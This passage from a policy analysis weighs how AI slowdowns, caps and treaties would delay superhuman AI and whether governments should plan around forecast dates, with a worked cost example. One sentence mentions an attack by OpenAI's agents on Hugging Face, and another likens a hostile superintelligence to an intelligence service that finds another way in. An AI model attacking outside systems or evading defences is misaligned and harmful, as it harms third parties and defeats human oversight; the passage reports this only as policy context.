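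### What shortens or extends a delay

A limit that does not restrict chip production loses part of its effect when it ends. Suppose chips and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, and governments stop all training and research for three years while companies keep buying chips. When the pause ends, developers would be three years behind in algorithms but not in computing power. A milestone that was five years away would then come about 18 months late. That delay might be shorter, because developers would also have more chips for experiments. A milestone that was one year away would come about two years late, because nobody could reach it until the pause ended.

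Companies may also hurry to finish their largest training runs before a limit begins, for example if a law is due to take effect in four months.

Secret AI projects matter more the longer a slowdown lasts. They could hardly overtake the leaders during a 60-day wait, but those enforcing a decades-long treaty would have to keep finding them as the computing power needed for such projects falls.

The most obvious way to extend a delay is to bring in more countries. Better security at AI companies would help too, since an American slowdown lasts longer if China cannot copy American work. A short delay can also lead to a longer one. Larsen and Dean expect their cap to be too weak to prevent disaster on its own, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. Lifland would go further by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States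 is serious, and then negotiating. Predicting whether a first step will lead to a second requires a political forecast, which none of the models includes.

The table lists the main choices. Unless otherwise noted, the delay is to the arrival of the first superhuman AI, or of the automated AI researcher that would soon lead to it.

| Choice | Who decides | Status in December 2026 | Plausible delay | Quality of the evidence |
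|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | US government | Request from July | None by itself | Good: the letter asks only for tools |
| Six-week postponement of training | Anthropic | Under way | 2–3 days | Weak: one model, probably a little low |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Experiment | 2–5 weeks | Weak: one model, assumes the wait continues and rivals don't overtake |
| 60–90 day wait | Congress | Amodei's proposal | 2–5 months | Weak: two analyses with the same model |
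| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | Companies or legislatures | Larsen and Dean's proposal | About a year | Weak: its proposers' rough estimate |
| SB 27 | California | Bill introduced on 8 December | At most about a year | Very weak: the bill has no numbers yet |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI companies | Proposal from 30 November | Depends on limits that nobody has set | None yet |
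| White House accord | President and six companies | Voluntary; the White House may make it binding | None required | Good: it contains no limit on pace |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress and president | Bill, not passed | About six months if China continues | Weak: a guess about China's lag |
| US–China agreement without global enforcement | Both governments | Trump has rejected cooperation on safety | A couple of years | Weak: expert judgement |
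| MIRI's treaty | United States, China and most other countries | Draft | Potentially decades | Very weak: depends on policing research |
| UN framework and Paris Call | Governments and companies | A call for talks; a signed declaration | None directly | Good: neither sets a limit |
| Chinese AI law | Chinese government | In preparation | Little while US companies lead | Weak: terms unknown |
| Export controls on chips | US government | In force; bills would tighten them | Delay China by a disputed amount; could prolong a US slowdown | Weak: nobody can observe China without the controls |
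| More data centres, subsidies and faster permits | US government | Trump backs more data centres | Earlier arrival, mostly after 2027 | Weak: depends on how much computing they add |

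## What policymakers can use a timeline for

Governments must choose among these policies before anyone knows when superhuman AI will arrive, and people disagree about how much a timeline should influence the choice. Some think an early date is the most urgent thing a legislature could learn. Others would plan without a date, because they think either that forecasters cannot supply a reliable one or that the best policies do not depend on it.

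### Treating the date as a deadline

Governments build institutions slowly because a new agency needs a law, a budget, staff and some experience before it is much use. Lifland and colleagues concluded in November that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody slows development. If they are right, an agency that opens in 2029 will be about two years late. They hurried to publish that forecast "given the urgency of the topic", and warned that it might contain modelling errors.

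An early date affects which policies are worth attempting. Miles Brundage used to advise OpenAI's leaders on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years at most. He thought this left little time to create new institutions, so he was particularly interested in what governments could do with their existing legal powers.

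People who would plan around early dates usually argue that preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started in the 2020s has only trained its experts and built its testing laboratories early, and both will have been useful in the meantime. On the other hand, premature rules can burden start-ups more than large companies, hamper defensive uses of AI, and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. Taken to an extreme, the argument would also justify almost any precaution, because a large enough catastrophe outweighs any harm the precaution does. It is much stronger for inexpensive preparations than for burdensome restrictions.

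Forecasters who disagree about the date can still agree on some policies. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty.

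They disagreed about a pause, which Erdil thinks would be premature. The episode's subtitle is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that cannot last forever may do more good later, when voters understand the danger and researchers have more advanced systems to study. But that is true only if the later pause still starts before the danger arrives, so anyone who argues for waiting is also relying on a timeline.

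A government that acts on a deadline also has to consider what happens if the predicted event doesn't occur by then. Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research was only "slightly more likely than not in 2027", and might come in 2028 or 2029. By that estimate, there is close to an even chance that it won't happen in 2027, and officials who were told only "2027" may then ignore the next warning.

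### Aiming for resilience instead

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) against basing policy on such numbers. They expect AI to be transformative, but only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it.

They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, such as an insurer's count of past car accidents, or a known set of possibilities, such as the deck from which a poker player calculates the odds. Nobody has either for AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. It is also uncertain whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate wealth and power. Making AI widely available would help people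 defend themselves against criminals who use it, but could release a superintelligence. Finally, they think a democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of a contested belief that reasonable people can reject.

Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and limit the harm. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
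- building the ability to respond, for example with more technical experts in government and more research on AI risks
- direct measures that help whatever happens, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers
- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as promoting openly released models

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They would also pursue the fourth cautiously, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than expected. So even on their account, a government needs some judgement about how AI will develop before it can choose policies in the fourth group. This judgement matters because companies cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

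Their argument about probabilities is also stronger against estimates of catastrophe than against timelines. No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so nobody can check those estimates. Forecasters can at least check their predictions of benchmarks and revenue, although the results provide little evidence about when the last obstacle to superhuman AI will be overcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compared it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and contrasted both with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. The AI Futures Project replied later in 2025 that estimates for nuclear war also rest on judgement. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at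 16% or lower, and another quarter put it at 40% or higher.

The reply then turns to covid and the two groups that the economist Tyler Cowen described in early March 2020. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" expected the world to carry on much as usual, because it usually does. The growthers were right, and governments that waited for certainty acted too late. The AI Futures Project concedes that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but argues that great uncertainty is no reason to behave as if a danger were absent.

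That point is correct, but it doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to prepare for harm without relying on anyone's numerical forecast. A stronger objection to their view is that resilience might not be enough. Defences such as email filters and security training work against ordinary criminals, but the AI Futures Project compares a hostile superintelligence to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which would find another way in.

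### Narayanan and Kapoor in 2026

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) also defends resilience. It argues that limits on access to powerful AI would gain a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. It proposes using that time to help hospitals, schools and power grids find weaknesses in their computer systems, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

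This work also takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is not known for doing this well. If superhuman AI arrives in 2027, most hospitals will not have finished the work. Resilience may be the right aim for any date, but a government with 18 months needs to start with different hospitals, or different weaknesses, than one with 18 years.

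They have also become more explicit about what would change their view. In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework was right "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for instance from recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly improving their successors). On 10 November, the same day that Lifland and colleagues published their forecast of 2027, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. It will regularly test whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of self-improvement. In the first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

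In a separate note, Narayanan suggests that regulators should focus on AI research that runs without human involvement, which he considers a better target than computing power or superintelligence. Amodei's waiting period and Larsen and Dean's cap are aimed at much the same process. The two camps still disagree about how soon this kind of research will matter, but both now want governments to monitor how much AI research is done by AI.

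### Policies that suit any date

Before he argued for urgency, Brundage (2022) argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* that the right actions were mostly the same across the more realistic range of timelines. He accepted that a government would behave differently if AGI were one year away rather than a hundred. Between those extremes, he thought governments should start serious regulation, companies should get better at assessing the risks of their systems, and competent people should join both. In his view, existing systems already gave good reasons to do all of this.

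He also doubted that knowing a date would help much. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues at OpenAI were confident that AI would soon be far better at producing text and images. They were right, but this helped them prepare less than one might expect. They still had to examine each system once it existed, because some of its risks were impossible to anticipate, and they still had to persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

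Brundage connected this to a dilemma that David Collingridge described for technology in general. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and change is difficult. Collingridge's answer was to govern in small, reversible steps and learn from each one.

Brundage thought a forecast could supply only part of the information policymakers need while change is still easy, because it cannot supply the details. But a timeline does indicate how many times a government could pass a rule, see how it works and revise it. If each round takes two years, a government that starts in January 2027 could complete nine rounds before superhuman AI arrived in 2045, but none before an arrival in mid-2028. Collingridge's approach depends on having time for mistakes, so it becomes less useful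 as the arrival date gets closer.

Some campaigners for a pause take a stronger position than Brundage did. They say the risk is already too high, a pause is the right response, and a plan that changes with every new forecast must be fragile. They also think people abandon good projects because the benefits would peak in 2029, forgetting that a project can do some good before its peak and that AI may arrive later than the median forecast.

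Those are good reasons to ignore monthly revisions, but weaker reasons to ignore dates altogether. If the decisive choices come before January 2029, the present US administration will make them, so a campaigner needs to persuade different politicians than if the choices come later. The drawbacks of a pause also depend on the date. If superhuman AI is decades away, a long pause now gives up the benefits of weaker systems for years, while researchers may not yet be able to study the systems that worry them most.

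By 2024 Brundage had changed his mind and concluded that "most policymakers won't act unless they perceive the situation as urgent", though he still thought that many of the right policies were fairly independent of the exact timeline. His example was pandemic preparedness, which governments neglected before covid despite many warnings. So a date may be politically necessary even when it doesn't affect which policy is best. Campaigners therefore have a motive to choose the most alarming forecast, and policymakers have reason to ask who produced it and what it assumes. Brundage wanted advocates to show credibly that the situation is urgent, and he left OpenAI partly because people dismiss such claims as hype when they come from the industry.

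### Whether a date makes a choice look like fate

Another objection is that forecast dates make superhuman AI sound like something people can only wait for. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology "prophets" who promote the idea that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. If voters believe this, the only questions left are who will build it and how soon, and a legislature that could have said no may never consider doing so.

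Titles and introductions sometimes omit the condition on which a forecast depends. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues holds only if nobody deliberately slows development, but its title is *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In the interview with Erdil, Kokotajlo warned of losing control of AI "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies", but Patel's written introduction says simply that he expects superintelligence next year. Most people read only titles and introductions, so many will have seen a prediction without its condition.

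Forecasters defend giving dates by saying they want people to make a choice. Lifland and colleagues, for example, want a pause. Calls for a slowdown multiplied during 2026 as forecasts moved earlier, which suggests that early dates did not make people passive. This isn't proof, because other events, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, also encouraged those calls. Early dates may still have made some governments more determined to race.

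A forecast that benefits a company can also be true. Critics have shown that talk of inevitability is convenient for the industry, but judging the pace of AI research requires measurements such as METR's. The critics' objection is to unconditional dates, and a forecaster can meet most of it by giving a headline figure for each policy.

### RAND's recommendations

Sarma and colleagues want governments to use forecasts to organise their planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on how likely either is. They look for events that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, and Sarma and colleagues want AI scenarios included, even very early ones. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power, investment and the general movement towards earlier dates as robust evidence, and give specific dates their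 lowest rating.

Preparing for any scenario that is plausible and serious avoids arguments about whether the chance of superhuman AI by 2030 is 20% or 40%. But a government cannot prepare fully for every such scenario, and to divide a budget it needs at least a rough idea of which are more likely. Sarma and colleagues partly address this problem with their advice to ask how each investment or diplomatic choice would change the forecast.

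They also sort policies by how much they depend on the date.

| Policy | When to act | Dependence on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise in government, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | Now | Low |
| Research, computing infrastructure and training of specialists | Continuously | Low |
| Security and safety measures | When a system demonstrates a dangerous ability, which may be before its release | High for strict rules in the near term, which assume an early date |
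| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity visibly change, but with the machinery built beforehand | High for a policy of waiting, which assumes a late date |

Waiting to see whether AI displaces workers, as in the last row, is riskier than it sounds because unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to pass and set up. A government that starts only when job losses appear will have nothing ready for the first people affected. Retraining might not help anyway if AI automated many kinds of office work at once, because there might be few comparable jobs to retrain for.

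Policies with "low" dependence are a good choice across a wide range of dates, but they may do little if superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Sarma and colleagues admit that on the shortest credible timelines, many of their preparations would not be finished in time.

For policies that do depend on the date, Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on events that would make a government reconsider. They suggest two such events, AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should lead officials to revise any plan that assumes a long timeline. However, they advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and policy hardly changed. When AI reaches a threshold, people argue about what it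 means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee.

Both of their examples have become hard to judge within a year. A programmer would surely have needed far more than several weeks for the 500,000-line translation that AI finished in 2026, but officials could still dispute whether translation counts as a project and how much help the AI had. For automated research, Anthropic publishes a chart of automation levels. According to Narayanan, the highest level is still at 0%, while the one below it is rising. Whether AI has "substantially automated" half of research depends on which level a government counts.

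Leaving the response open also has a drawback, since officials may reconsider and then do nothing. A legislature could reduce both problems by committing to vote within, say, 60 days of the trigger, without deciding the result in advance. Even then, a trigger helps only if enough time remains to respond. If AI automates half of AI research six months before it surpasses the best researchers, a four-year programme should start long before either happens.

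### A safeguard that takes four years

An invented example shows when the date changes a decision. In January 2027 a government expects superhuman AI to do $100 billion of preventable damage when it arrives. It has two possible safeguards:

- A full safeguard takes four years to build, costs $20 billion and prevents all the damage. If the government waits until 2035 to start, it will know more and pay only $15 billion.
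- A stopgap takes one year, costs $10 billion and prevents $40 billion of damage, but AI outgrows it after 2030.

The table gives the damage prevented minus the cost, in billions of dollars. The last column is the average if the chances of the three dates are 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Choice | AI arrives in mid-2028 | AI arrives in 2034 | AI arrives in 2045 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the full safeguard now | −20 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
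| Do nothing until 2035, then start it | 0 | 0 | 85 | 34 |
| Stopgap now, full safeguard from 2035 | 30 | −10 | 75 | 36 |
| Stopgap and full safeguard now | 10 | 70 | 70 | 52 |

Suppose first that superhuman AI can arrive only in 2028 or 2045. Starting the full safeguard now is then never the best choice, because it would be ready too late for 2028 and could be started later for 2045. The government only has to decide whether to buy the stopgap. The stopgap costs $10 billion and would save $40 billion if AI arrived in 2028, so it is worth buying if the chance of a 2028 arrival is above 25%.

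A new forecast that raised the chance of 2028 from 30% to 90% would not change the government's decision, since it should buy the stopgap in both cases. A smaller rise, from 20% to 30%, would reverse the decision because it crosses the threshold for buying. Erdil's 20% is below that threshold and Kokotajlo's 50% or more is above it, so the government should buy the stopgap on Kokotajlo's forecast but not on Erdil's. If the stopgap prevented $60 billion of damage, the threshold would fall to about 17%, and the government should buy it on either forecast.

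The stakes matter in the same way. If all the damage figures were a hundred times larger, the stopgap would be worth adopting at any chance above 0.25%, and hardly anyone's timeline would be late enough to rule it out. People who expect superhuman AI at very different dates can therefore agree on cheap precautions against a huge danger. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this reasoning because nobody has a sound way to estimate the damage.

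### Planning for a wide spread of dates

Once 2034 is added to the possible dates, the chances in the table imply that the government should buy both safeguards now. The full safeguard was never worth starting when only 2028 and 2045 were possible. With 2034 included, it is worth starting once the chance of a mid-2030s arrival passes about 11%, if the chance of 2028 stays at 30%. A debate between people who predict 2028 and people who predict 2045 would miss this, because neither side is arguing for the mid-2030s dates that justify most of the spending.

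Planning for the median date would also be a mistake. The median in this example is 2034, and a government sure of that date would build only the full safeguard. On average, that costs just $2 billion more than buying both, but it leaves the government with no protection in the 30% of cases where AI arrives in 2028.

Real forecasts are at least as spread out as this. Lifland's August forecast for the automated coder had a middle 80% range of 2027 to 2070. A government that takes such a range seriously needs some measures that are ready within months and others that mature in the 2030s. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI, similarly recommends that governments build the capacity to respond to a broad range of outcomes. It assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about what such AI will be able to do.

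Better forecasts would still be valuable. A government that knew the exact date could choose the best row for each column and would gain $67 billion on average instead of $52 billion. A perfect forecast is therefore worth $15 billion, which is more than the stopgap costs. But the government would not need most of the detail in it. It should do the same thing in 2027 whether AI will arrive in 2045 or 2060. Precise dates matter around the end of 2030, because the full safeguard would be ready by early 2031 but not by late 2030.

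The stopgap in this example is useless if AI arrives in 2027 but still working if it arrives in 2030. Sarma and colleagues write that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 is "a distinction of limited operational consequence", which is true of a policy that takes ten years or one that takes a week. Officials can find out which differences matter to them by listing how long each policy takes and asking forecasters for the chance that AI arrives before each one is ready.

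The same list shows how long a slowdown would have to delay AI. If AI would otherwise arrive in mid-2028, the full safeguard needs a delay of about two and a half years. A waiting period that delayed AI by two to five months would be too short, and a two-year agreement between the United States and China would fall just short. With a delay of two and a half years, starting the full safeguard now would gain $80 billion in the first column instead of losing $20 billion. A legislature that voted on the two measures separately might reject both, since the safeguard would be too late without the delay, and the delay would only postpone the damage unless someone used the time to build a safeguard.
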